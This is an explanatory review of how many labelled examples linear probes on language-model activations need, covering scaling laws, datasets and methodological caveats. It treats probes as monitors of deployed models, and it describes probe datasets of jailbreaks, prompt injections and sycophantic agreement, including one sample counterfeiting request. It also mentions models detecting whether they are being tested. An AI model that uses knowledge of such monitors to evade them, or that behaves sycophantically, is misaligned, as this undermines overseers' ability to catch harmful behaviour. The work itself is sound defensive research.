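# Model size and the number of labelled examples a linear probe needs

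## What a linear probe is and how its need for labels is measured

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and scores the text for one property, such as whether a statement is false or a request is harmful. Researchers use probes to study what neural networks represent, and AI companies have begun to use them to monitor deployed models. Training a probe requires labelled examples, which are texts paired with the right answer, and these take time and money to produce. It would therefore help to know whether a probe on a larger language model needs fewer labelled examples to reach a given accuracy. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers a developer sets by training the model on text.

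Most of the direct evidence comes from two papers posted in October 2026. In the much larger one, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models from five families, and the number of labels needed mostly fell as model size increased. But "needs fewer labels" can mean two things, and distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Qwen2.5, the model family that Wu and Wei study most closely, the vector's length ranges from 896 numbers in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest. Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the model has to compute these vectors anyway. As Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point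 out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the only addition is the probe's own computation.

The probe multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in an activation $x$ by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and turns the sum into a probability:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b, \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x)}}$$

Training means choosing the weights. Suppose there are $D$ labels, with $y_i = 1$ for a positive example (one that shows the property) and $y_i = 0$ for a negative one. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

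$$-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\Big[y_i\log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,(w_1^2+\dots+w_d^2)$$

The sum is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe gives the right answer a low probability. The last term is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The language model stays fixed.

With few labels, the penalty strongly affects which weights the probe learns. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a probe that reads one activation has 3,584 weights. Given 32 labelled examples, infinitely many choices of those weights will almost always classify all 32 correctly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty, the weights would also grow without limit, since larger weights push the probabilities closer to 0 and 1. The penalty addresses both problems by favouring small weights. Wu and Wei try eight penalty strengths, from 0.0001 to 1,000, and choose one for each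 random draw of training examples.

A text has many tokens and a model has many layers, so the designer must also decide which activations the probe reads. A last-token linear probe reads one layer at the last token of the input. An all-layer linear probe, which Wu and Wei call CC++, reads every layer and scores every token. On the same 7-billion-parameter model, the all-layer probe has 100,352 weights.

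### From a score to a count of labels

The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Wu and Wei use the probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC, so lower is better.

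A weakness of AUROC for monitoring is that it averages over all thresholds, whereas a deployed monitor needs one that flags very few harmless requests. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, consider AUROC unreliable at such low false-positive rates. They use a variant that covers only false-positive rates between 0.001 and 0.1, spaced logarithmically. One cannot convert the number of labels needed for a probe error of 0.10 into the number needed for one false alarm per thousand harmless requests.

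A learning curve plots probe error against the number of training labels, both classes together. To draw one, a researcher trains the same kind of probe again and again on growing samples and scores each probe on the same separate test set. Wu and Wei do this at ten label counts between 32 and one million, with three random draws at each. Three quantities then describe the curve:

- The floor is the probe error that a given model approaches as labels become plentiful. Nobody has unlimited labels, so the floor is always an estimate; Wu and Wei base theirs on the errors at the largest label count.
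- The half-way point is the number of labels at which the probe has covered half the distance from chance to its floor. With a floor of 0.10, that is where the error has come down from 0.50 to 0.30.
- Labels to target is the number of labels at which the probe first reaches a stated error. If the target lies below the floor, no number is enough.

### Two claims that come apart

"Larger models need fewer labels" may mean that a larger model has a lower floor, so its probe ends up better, or that it approaches its floor with fewer labels, wherever that floor is. Neither claim implies the other, as two invented learning curves show. The small model has a floor of 0.10 and a half-way point of 100 labels, while the large model has a floor of 0.04 and a half-way point of 1,000 labels. For both, the share of the distance to the floor that remains after $D$ labels is $h/(h+D)$, where $h$ is the half-way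 point.

| Labels | Probe error, small model | Probe error, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.458 |
| 300 | 0.200 | 0.394 |
| 1,000 | 0.136 | 0.270 |
| 3,000 | 0.113 | 0.155 |
| 5,900 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 10,000 | 0.104 | 0.082 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.045 |

The claim about floors is true of these two models, but the claim about speed is false. Which model needs fewer labels depends on the target error. For a target of 0.20, the small model needs 300 labels and the large one about 1,900. For a target of 0.08, the large model needs 10,500 and the small one never reaches it. The error curves cross at 5,900 labels and an error of about 0.107, so anyone who reports a single target in effect chooses which model appears to need fewer labels.

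A lower floor can also be mistaken for faster learning. If the two models keep their floors but both have a half-way point of 1,000, the small model needs 7,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15 and the large one needs about 3,200. With any given number of labels, both curves have covered the same fraction of the distance to their floors, so the whole saving comes from the large model's lower floor. Comparing half-way points avoids this mistake, but the half-way point marks a different error for each model (0.30 and 0.27 here). Explaining why a label count fell therefore requires both the floor and the half-way point. In Wu and Wei's main series both mostly fall as models grow, so the label counts alone cannot show how much each contributes.

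The number of labels a probe needs is different from two similar-sounding quantities. The first is the amount of text a model needs in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it acquires its general abilities. The established scaling laws for language models relate a model's prediction loss to its size and the amount of pretraining text. A probe's labels are used only after pretraining, and they don't change the model. The second is the number of worked examples a user should put in a prompt so that the model itself gives the right answer. In that case the model answers in text, and nobody trains a classifier. A model could learn a pattern from a few examples in its prompt and still need many labels for a probe, or the reverse.

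### Why labels are scarce

A probe's weights are specific to one model. Another model's activations may have a different length, and even if the lengths match, the hundredth number in one need not correspond to the hundredth in the other. Wu and Wei therefore write that a safety team must retrain its probe for each new model and each new area of harm, and that this requires new labels. The claim about labels seems too strong for a new model, because the labels belong to the texts, and a prompt that an expert judged harmful last year can also be run through this year's model. Wu and Wei themselves use the same six datasets for all 20 models. New labels are needed when the area of harm is new, or when the probe is meant to detect something about the model's own behaviour, such as whether its answer is deceptive, since each model then produces its own examples.

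The other difficulty is that some harmful behaviour is rare. Cunningham and colleagues assume, without measuring, that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of real traffic. If the fraction were one in 10,000, a team would have to read about a million prompts to find 100 positive examples. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this search by having Claude models write their training data, about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons.

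The need for labels matters in practice. Google has put probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyber attacks, and Kramár and colleagues describe the work behind them. These harmful prompts closely resemble ordinary requests from people who defend computer systems, so a labeller presumably needs to know the field to tell them apart.

### Earlier ways of scoring the whole curve

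Before anyone fitted laws to probe error and model size, researchers had already found that accuracy at a single dataset size is a poor score for a probe. With enough data, a probe could do nearly as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed to count bits instead. Imagine that Alice knows the labels, that Bob has only the activations, and that Alice must send Bob the labels as briefly as possible. In the "online" version she sends a first small block of $t_1$ labels without any help, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, and they repeat this on ever larger blocks until all $n$ labels have gone across:

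$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels, and $S$ is the number of blocks. A label that the probe gave a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits to encode, while one it gave a probability of 0.5 takes one bit. A probe that predicts well after training on few labels therefore gives a short code, and the total code length is related to the area under the learning curve. A second version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and adds the bits needed to encode the labels given those weights. The two versions gave similar results.

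Voita and Titov tested the measure on ELMo, an early language model, using a small neural network as the probe rather than a linear one. The real task was to label each word's part of speech. In the control task, each word had a randomly chosen tag, so the only useful information in the activations was the word's identity. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags had a longer code, as expected, at 302,000 bits compared with 173,000 for the real ones. The method is still in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

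Description length has two drawbacks as a measure of how many labels a probe needs. It combines the lowest loss the probe can reach and how quickly the probe gets there into one number, and it depends on the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, illustrated the second drawback with an extreme case. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the raw bits from which a fixed rule computes the label. The noisy copy gives its best, imperfect accuracy at once, while the raw bits are useless until there are enough examples to work out the rule, after which they give perfect accuracy. Any score at a fixed dataset size therefore favours the noisy copy when the dataset is small and the raw bits when it is large.

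They address this by setting a target loss, ε, and finding a representation's ε sample complexity, the smallest number of examples $n$ at which a probe's expected loss is at most ε. This is the same as labels to target, but with cross-entropy loss in place of probe error. A companion measure, surplus description length, adds up how far the loss exceeds ε at each dataset size, so it stops growing once the probe reaches the target.

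Loss curves also crossed on real data. On images of handwritten digits, Whitney and colleagues compared features from an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) with features from a network pretrained on photographs. The autoencoder's features gave a lower loss with 60 examples (0.70 against 0.88) but a higher loss with 31,936 (0.13 against 0.05). The pretrained network's features needed 3,395 examples to reach a loss of 0.1, which the autoencoder's features did not reach with all the available data.

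*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) covers how many examples a researcher needs to tell two probing set-ups apart, a different question from the one its title suggests. The researcher runs a small pilot study and puts half the difference between the two results into a generalisation bound, a formula for how far a trained classifier can fall short of the best possible one. Solving for the number of examples gives the recommended training set size. In the paper's experiments, the recommended sizes always gave a statistical power above 0.8, so the method seems adequate for comparisons.

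The bound is a poor guide to how many labels a probe needs. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a margin of 0.05 requires about 40,000 examples for activations of length 4,096. They count the possible probes by multiplying $2^{32}$ values per weight by 4,097 weights. But the weights vary independently, so the count should be $(2^{32})^{4097}$, and the same formula would then give about 73 million examples. Wu and Wei's probes, some of which take far longer inputs, reach useful accuracy with thousands of labels or fewer.

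## Measured label counts for models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

The number of labels a probe needs depends heavily on the model. When Wu and Wei trained all-layer probes to detect false statements, probes on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, needed about 310,000 labels to reach an error of 0.20, while probes on the largest, with 72 billion, needed about 480. The count does not fall steadily between these two sizes, and it also depends on the choice of target and on what counts as a label.

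### Models and measurements

The 20 models come from five families: seven sizes of Qwen2.5, four each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, three of Ministral-3 and two of OLMo-3. All are base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to act as assistants. Most of the evidence on size comes from Qwen2.5, because its largest model has 147 times as many parameters as its smallest, while the ratio is at most 12 in every other family.

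Wu and Wei trained last-token and all-layer probes on each model for six tasks. They used ten label counts, each about 3.2 times the one before, and averaged the AUROC over the three random draws at each count. They tested all probes for a task on the same 36,000 examples, so chance differences in the test set should matter little. But in three of the six tasks, every fact or request appears in ten different framings, which leaves only 1,800 distinct pairs.

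### Six datasets of minimal pairs

Wu and Wei built new datasets because the public ones were too small and too easy. A classifier that only counts words could often tell the two classes apart. If harmful requests contain words that harmless ones lack, a probe only needs to detect those words. Even a small model's activations carry that information, so a larger model could do only slightly better.

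Wu and Wei's remedy is the minimal pair, two examples that share all their text except the words that decide the label. In one pair from the Truth dataset, the true statement is "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army," which a fixed template generates from Wikidata5M, a public collection of facts. The false statement, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps," uses a branch that is correct for someone else. Both statements name Darnell, and each branch is correct for someone, so neither the name nor the branch alone reveals the label. To separate the two statements, a probe needs activations that carry information linking Darnell to the Army.

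The other datasets apply the same idea to different properties.

| Task | What a positive example contains | What differs within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A false statement | The name or value that completes the statement |
| Sycophancy | An assistant agreeing with a user's false claim | The claim; the assistant's reply stays the same |
| Policy violation | Content that falls under the policy clause shown with it | The clause |
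| General harm | A harmful request | The words that make it harmful |
| Jailbreak | A harmful request inside a text or code meant to get past a model's safety training | The words that make it harmful |
| Prompt injection | A harmful instruction inside data that an AI agent reads, such as an e-mail | The words that make it harmful |

The six tests are not independent, because Sycophancy reuses facts from Truth, and Jailbreak and Prompt injection reuse the requests from General harm. Claude models wrote those requests, starting from public collections of harmful prompts. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer produces passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless one has "stage money" instead.

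The pairs in General harm are also less minimal than the name implies. The median pair differs in seven words, and only 15% differ in three or fewer. Some words are still more common in one version of a pair than the other. Even after a correction, 7,377 more of the 522,671 pairs had "never" only in the harmful version than had it only in the harmless one. This cue is weak, but a probe trained on hundreds of thousands of labels could learn some of it.

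Regardless of wording, Truth is harder because Wu and Wei split it by type of fact, so that no type appears in both the training and the test data. For example, a probe has to judge statements about marriages after training only on other types of fact. In General harm, the test requests are new but come from the same process as the training requests. This difference may explain some of the gap in label counts between the two tasks.

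Truth also depends on what a model has learned in pretraining. Wu and Wei deliberately include obscure subjects, and if a small model never learned which branch Darnell served in, a probe can't find that fact in its activations. For Sycophancy, they tried to avoid this problem by keeping only the facts for which a small assistant model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, answered "yes" to the true statement and "no" to the false one. About one pair in eight passed. Random answers would have passed one in four, so the filter gives little assurance that the smallest model has learned the remaining facts.

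### The counts

The table below gives the number of labels the all-layer probe needs to reach a target error on Qwen2.5 models. B stands for billions of parameters. Wu and Wei interpolate between the label counts they tested and round to two significant figures. Each column is one task at one target error, and a dash means that a million labels were not enough.

| Model | Truth, 0.20 | Truth, 0.10 | General harm, 0.20 | General harm, 0.10 | Policy violation, 0.20 | Policy violation, 0.10 |
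|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 310,000 | – | 600 | 560,000 | 200,000 | – |
| 1.5B | 11,000 | – | 210 | 7,100 | 23,000 | – |
| 3B | 3,100 | – | 110 | 1,400 | 2,900 | 410,000 |
| 7B | 6,200 | – | 96 | 920 | 2,600 | 220,000 |
| 14B | 2,100 | 17,000 | 69 | 460 | 1,800 | 150,000 |
| 32B | 4,700 | 9,900 | 34 | 350 | 1,600 | 110,000 |
| 72B | 480 | 2,900 | ≤32 | 120 | 1,100 | 88,000 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of labels needed for an error of 0.20 falls by a factor of about 650 on Truth, about 180 on Policy violation and at least 19 on General harm. Much of the fall on Truth comes between 0.5B and 1.5B, where the count drops 28-fold. It drops another 23-fold from 1.5B to 72B. On Policy violation, the count falls only from 2,900 labels at 3B to 1,100 at 72B.

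The smallest model needs so many labels because the target error is close to the lowest it can reach. On Truth it never reaches 0.15, so 0.20 is near its limit, where the learning curve is so flat that a slight improvement takes an enormous number of labels. On General harm, lowering the target error from 0.15 to 0.10 similarly raises the number of labels the 0.5B model needs from 3,200 to 560,000, while the 72B model goes from 36 to 120. The 0.5B model therefore needs about 90 times as many labels as the 72B model at 0.15 and about 4,700 times as many at 0.10.

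So there is no single answer to how many times fewer labels a larger model needs. The half-way point does not require choosing a common target, and Wu and Wei estimate that on Truth it falls from 8,177 labels at 0.5B to 243 at 72B, a factor of 34. Much of the difference between this factor and the factor of 650 comes from the larger model's lower floor.

Some models miss strict error targets even with a million labels. On Truth, no model below 14B reaches an error of 0.10. Reaching 0.05 takes at least the 3B model on General harm, the 14B model on Sycophancy and the 32B model on Prompt injection, and on the other three tasks even the 72B model does not reach it. More than a million labels might be enough in some of these cases, because a dash does not prove that the target lies below the floor. For the 7B model on Truth, for example, Wu and Wei estimate a floor slightly below 0.10.

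The counts in the table are not the lowest possible. On Truth, the last-token probe has lower error than the all-layer probe when labels are few, so a team that needs only a few thousand labels with the all-layer probe could use fewer by switching to the last-token probe. The table also covers only one model family. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Wu and Wei's estimated half-way point on Truth ranges from about 140 labels in Qwen3.5 to about 1,200 in Qwen2.5. The half-way points of the 1.5B and 72B models within Qwen2.5 differ by roughly the same factor, so a model's family can matter as much as its size.

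### Larger models that need more labels

On Truth, the number of labels needed increases at two of the steps up in model size. At an error of 0.20, it rises from 3,100 for the 3B model to 6,200 for the 7B model, and from 2,100 for the 14B model to 4,700 for the 32B model. The 32B model also needs more labels than the 3B model, despite being about ten times as large.

The reversal between 14B and 32B occurs because their learning curves cross. The 32B model needs 4,700 labels for an error of 0.20, 6,800 for 0.15 and 9,900 for 0.10. All three values were interpolated along a straight line between measurements at 3,162 and 10,000 labels. From that line, the 32B probe's error must have been about 0.25 at 3,162 labels and just under 0.10 at 10,000. The 14B model's error was below 0.20 at 3,162 labels but still above 0.10 at 10,000, so it needs fewer labels than the 32B model for the looser targets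 and more for the strictest one.

One unlucky draw could explain the gap at 3,162 labels, but that seems unlikely. The gap is at least 0.05, and Wu and Wei average over only three draws, so the error on that draw would have to be off by at least 0.15. They give no margins of error for the label counts.

The 7B model also does worse than the 3B model on Jailbreak, where it needs 61,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15 and the 3B model needs 23,000. This makes its poor results harder to attribute to chance. On Sycophancy the two models perform almost equally well. The 32B model does worse than the 14B model only on Truth.

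A shortage of layers cannot explain both reversals. The 7B model has fewer layers than the 3B model (28 against 36), but the 32B model has more than the 14B model (64 against 48). The type of probe is a better candidate. With the last-token probe, the half-way point on Truth falls at every step, including from 127 labels at 3B to 99 at 7B and from 65 at 14B to 63 at 32B. If truth were simply harder to read from the larger models' activations, this probe should have needed more labels too. The cause seems more likely to lie partly in how the all-layer probe combines layers and tokens, or in how it trains, though nobody has tested this directly.

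The general trend is a weak guide for choosing between neighbouring model sizes, because a model twice as large may need half as many labels or twice as many.

### What counts as one label

Wu and Wei count each example as one label, so a minimal pair counts as two. They do not say whether they keep pairs together when they draw training examples, which makes a considerable difference when there are few labels. If they do, 32 labels cover 16 facts, each in a true and a false version. If they draw examples one by one from a pool of more than a million, 32 labels would almost certainly cover 32 different facts, and even 1,000 labels would contain fewer than one complete pair on average.

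A probe might learn more from 16 complete pairs than from 32 unrelated examples, because comparing the activations of two paired texts cancels out everything they share and leaves mostly the property of interest. Labels for real traffic would not normally come in pairs, so a team that collects them could need more labels than the table indicates. At a million labels, the difference between the two kinds of training set almost disappears for Truth, because the sample then contains most of the pool and therefore most of the pairs.

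Large label counts include many repeated facts. The Sycophancy dataset contains only 71,708 pairs of facts, each in ten framings, so a million labels cover at most about 70,000 distinct facts. A million unrelated conversations would make a much more varied training set. The error after a million labels may therefore overstate the true error floor for that task, though Wu and Wei do not test this.

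Both problems affect every model size in the same way, so neither is likely to reverse the comparison between small and large models. They matter more for the absolute numbers, which a safety team would need for its budget.

### Labels used to choose the settings

A more serious gap is that Wu and Wei do not state what data they use to choose each probe's settings, or whether the labels in that data count towards the total. For the last-token probe, they choose among five layers (eight for Gemma-4) and the eight penalty strengths, which makes at least 40 combinations. For the all-layer probe, they choose among three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. They score each finished probe once on the test set, which suggests that they do not use the test set to choose settings.

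So they choose the settings either with the training labels themselves, for example by training on some and checking on the rest, or with a separate labelled set. In the first case, the label count is accurate, but the choice is very unreliable at 32 labels. With 16 positive and 16 negative examples, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.08, which is probably larger than the differences between most of the 40 settings. In the second case, a probe with "32 labels" has used more than 32.

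Uncounted labels would also exaggerate the advantage of large models, because a fixed number of extra labels matters most for the models that appear to need the fewest. Suppose, for illustration, that every probe used 1,000 extra labels to choose its settings. On General harm at an error of 0.20, the smallest model would then need 1,600 labels and the largest about 1,030, so the ratio would shrink from at least 19 to about 1.6. On Truth, the ratio would shrink from about 650 to about 210.

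Wu and Wei do not explain how they chose the probe settings. This probably has little effect on the label counts in the table, because the all-layer probe has only three settings and a team could fix one of them in advance. The choice matters more for the last-token probe. At 100,000 labels, its best layer gives an error between 0.018 and 0.085 lower than the last layer, depending on the model. Results for that probe at 32 or 100 labels deserve some caution until Wu and Wei explain their choice.

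Reported training sizes can leave out many of the labels a probe relied on. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. To decide when to stop training, he used a separate labelled set of 290 to 1,908 conversations, depending on the property, which the reported sizes exclude. A probe trained on "10 samples" therefore relied on at least 300 labels.

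### Independent evidence

No other group seems to have repeated the measurements by Wu and Wei, who work at Anthropic and the University of Washington. Checkervarty's study is the closest in subject, as it also traces how probes improve with more training examples. He used four models from four families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and estimated for each learning curve how many examples a probe needed to make half of its total gain. The property being probed and the test set accounted for 42% to 45% of the variation in that number. The model, the method of generating the data and the detail of the instructions together accounted for less than 10%.

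Checkervarty's result is a reason to doubt that size dominates the need for labels across all settings, but it does not test the trend within one family and does not necessarily contradict the 34-fold fall in the half-way point. His four models come from different families, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of size from that of family, and their range of sizes is much narrower than that of Qwen2.5. He also left out curves that showed no improvement, and on the 1-billion-parameter model the probe for whether a reply follows the user's instruction could not learn at all.

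An earlier study, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), tested linear probes on 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Probes on larger models were better at detecting whether the model was facing a test or ordinary use. This agrees with Wu and Wei's results on accuracy but provides no evidence on how many labels the probes need.

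## The formulas for the floor and for the approach to it

A formula for the whole learning curve can separate the effect of a lower floor from that of a faster approach to it. Wu and Wei fit two formulas, which they call scaling laws. The first gives the floor from model size, and the second gives the remaining distance to the floor from model size and the number of labels. Wu and Wei chose these formulas because they fit the measurements, not because they follow from a theory of learning.

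### The floor

The first law starts from the all-layer probe's errors on Truth with a million labels, which fall from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the seven errors lie close to a straight line against model size. A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

$$F(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the floor and $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The best fit has $A = 0.147$, which is the floor of a model with one billion parameters, and $\alpha = 0.216$, which determines how quickly the floor falls with size. Each doubling of size multiplies the floor by $2^{-0.216} = 0.86$, so halving the floor takes about 25 times as many parameters. No model's error is more than 0.012 from the line.

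$N$ includes the embedding parameters, which turn each token into the model's first vector. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) left these out because its trends were cleaner without them. The choice matters most for small models, where embeddings make up a larger share of the parameters.

The power law can't hold below about 3.5 million parameters, where it gives a floor above 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, point out that an unbounded formula must eventually fit a bounded measure badly. The smallest model here is more than a hundred times larger than the 3.5-million-parameter threshold, so the problem doesn't affect these fits.

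The law is fitted at a million labels, but the 0.5B model's error is still falling at that point. It drops from about 0.20 at 310,000 labels to 0.18 at a million. The model's true floor may therefore be lower than the 0.17 the formula gives, and if so, size lowers the floor somewhat less than the law predicts.

### The approach to the floor

The second law adds to the floor whatever share $r$ of the distance between chance and the floor remains:

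$$E(N,D) = F(N) + \big(0.5 - F(N)\big)\,r, \qquad r = \frac{D_0}{D + D_0}$$

$D$ is the number of labels, and $D_0$ is the half-way point, the number of labels at which $r$ is one half. A tenth of the distance to the floor remains when $D$ is nine times $D_0$, and a hundredth remains when $D$ is 99 times $D_0$. The two invented learning curves in the first section have this shape.

The share already covered, $D/(D+D_0)$, is the simplest case of the Hill function, which the physiologist Archibald Hill used in 1910 to describe how haemoglobin binds oxygen. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), Thurstone proposed the same hyperbolic shape for data on animal learning. Wu and Wei compared the Hill function with five others. When each Qwen2.5 model had its own half-way point, the Hill function's average misfit on Truth (the root-mean-square difference between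 fitted and measured error) was 0.017. The next best function with one constant, an exponential, had a misfit of 0.028. Across ten combinations of model family and task, the Hill function fitted best in nine and the exponential in one.

The half-way points fitted to each model fall with size, though not steadily. On logarithmic axes their slope against model size is −0.51, close enough to −1/2 for Wu and Wei to replace the seven separate values with one constant, $B$:

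$$D_0 = \frac{B}{\sqrt N}, \qquad r = \frac{B}{B + D\sqrt N}$$

$B$ is the half-way point of a model with one billion parameters, and its best fit on Truth is 3,427 labels. Because $r$ depends on the number of labels $D$ and the number of parameters $N$ only through the product $D\sqrt N$, a model with four times as many parameters covers the same share of its distance with half as many labels. The next table compares the formula's half-way points with those fitted separately. The floors and the formula's half-way points are calculated from the published constants.

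| Model | Parameters (billions) | Floor from formula | Half-way point, fitted separately | Half-way point from formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.49 | 0.171 | 8,177 | 4,900 |
| 1.5B | 1.54 | 0.134 | 2,036 | 2,760 |
| 3B | 3.09 | 0.115 | 975 | 1,950 |
| 7B | 7.62 | 0.095 | 2,132 | 1,240 |
| 14B | 14.77 | 0.082 | 846 | 890 |
| 32B | 32.76 | 0.069 | 1,356 | 600 |
| 72B | 72.71 | 0.058 | 243 | 400 |

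The 7B and 32B models are far from the line, with half-way points 1.7 and 2.3 times the formula's values. The 3B model's half-way point is half the formula's value. The formula also understates how much the half-way point falls from the smallest model to the largest, giving a factor of 12 where the separate fits give a factor of 34.

Using one constant instead of seven raises the average misfit from 0.017 to 0.030. The largest miss is 0.115, probably for the 32B model at 3,162 labels, where the formula gives an error of 0.14 and the measured error would have been about 0.25. The square root is also uncertain. The slope of −0.51, fitted to seven points, has a standard error of 0.15, which is too large to distinguish an exponent of 1/2 from 1/3 or 2/3. The best exponent also varies a good deal between families and tasks.

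### A steepness constant for the last-token probe

The last-token probe improves more gradually as labels increase. Wu and Wei therefore add a steepness constant $g$, which all sizes in a family share:

$$r = \frac{B^g}{B^g + (D\sqrt N)^g}$$

With $g = 1$, this reduces to the earlier formula. The half-way point is still $B/\sqrt N$, but a smaller $g$ spreads the improvement over a wider range of label counts. When $g = 1$, a probe needs 81 times as many labels to cover 90% of the distance as to cover 10%. On Truth, the last-token probe on Qwen2.5 has $g = 0.61$, which raises that factor to about 1,300.

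The last-token probe starts improving much earlier, with $B = 304$ compared with 3,427 for the all-layer probe. Its separately fitted half-way points range from 1,788 labels at 0.5B to 15 at 72B. The last value is below 32, the smallest number of labels tested, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Constants for other families and tasks

The same two formulas describe all-layer probes on the other model families and tasks, but with different constants. OLMo-3 has only two sizes, so its floor line passes through both points whatever the true relation is.

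| Task and family | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | Average misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, Qwen2.5 | 0.147 | 0.216 | 3,427 | 0.030 |
| Truth, Qwen3.5 | 0.133 | 0.405 | 404 | 0.017 |
| Truth, Gemma-4 | 0.145 | 0.335 | 1,252 | 0.021 |
| Truth, Ministral-3 | 0.107 | 0.104 | 1,449 | 0.015 |
| Truth, OLMo-3 | 0.152 | 0.174 | 2,848 | 0.017 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 | 0.115 | 0.411 | 1,326 | 0.030 |
| Policy violation, Qwen2.5 | 0.129 | 0.162 | 2,388 | 0.040 |
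| General harm, Qwen2.5 | 0.054 | 0.412 | 112 | 0.040 |
| Jailbreak, Qwen2.5 | 0.172 | 0.207 | 2,135 | 0.025 |
| Prompt injection, Qwen2.5 | 0.093 | 0.189 | 111 | 0.045 |

On Truth, $B$ is 8.5 times as high for Qwen2.5 as for Qwen3.5. The half-way point falls with the square root of model size, so a Qwen2.5 model would need about 72 times as many parameters as a Qwen3.5 model to have the same half-way point.

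The formula without $g$ has the wrong shape for General harm and Prompt injection. When Wu and Wei let $g$ vary for the all-layer probe, the best value for General harm was 0.42, which reduced the average misfit from 0.040 to 0.012. For Prompt injection, the best value was 0.37, which reduced the average misfit from 0.045 to 0.015. Adding $g$ made little difference on most other tasks and families. The shape of the learning curve therefore depends on the task as well as on the type of probe.

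### From the formulas to a label count

To find the number of labels for a target error $T$, set $E(N,D) = T$ and solve for $D$:

$$T - F = (0.5 - F)\,\frac{D_0}{D + D_0} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D = D_0\,\frac{0.5 - T}{T - F}$$

The label count is the half-way point multiplied by a factor that depends on the floor. As the target approaches the floor, $T - F$ shrinks towards zero and the label count grows without limit. Including the steepness constant raises the fraction on the right to the power $1/g$, which makes the count even more sensitive to the floor.

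For a target error of 0.15 on Truth, the 7B model has a floor of 0.095 and a half-way point of 1,240 labels, so the formula gives $1{,}240 \times 0.35/0.055$, or about 7,900 labels. For the 72B model, it gives about 1,500. The measured counts are 16,000 for the 7B model and 790 for the 72B model. Wu and Wei do not publish this comparison; the calculated counts here and in the next table come from putting their constants into the formula.

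The calculated saving from 7B to 72B is a factor of about 5, which splits into two parts:

$$\frac{D_{7\text{B}}}{D_{72\text{B}}} = \underbrace{\frac{1{,}240}{400}}_{\text{half-way point: }3.1} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.15 - 0.058}{0.15 - 0.095}}_{\text{floor: }1.7} \approx 5$$

The measured saving is a factor of about 20. Most of the discrepancy comes from forcing the half-way points onto a smooth line. Using each model's own half-way point raises the first part from 3.1 to 8.8 and gives a saving of a factor of about 15.

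This split applies only to one pair of models and one target. Between the 1.5B and 72B models at the same target, the half-way point contributes a factor of 6.9 and the floor contributes a factor of 5.7. The floor contributes this much because the target, 0.15, is close to the 1.5B model's floor. More of the saving comes from the floor as the target gets stricter.

The same calculation for all seven models shows where the formula is reliable:

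| Model | Labels for error 0.15, one shared $B$ | Labels for error 0.15, own half-way point | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | out of reach | out of reach | not reached with a million |
| 1.5B | 60,000 | 44,000 | 200,000 |
| 3B | 20,000 | 9,800 | 8,500 |
| 7B | 7,900 | 13,500 | 16,000 |
| 14B | 4,600 | 4,400 | 3,700 |
| 32B | 2,600 | 5,900 | 6,800 |
| 72B | 1,500 | 930 | 790 |

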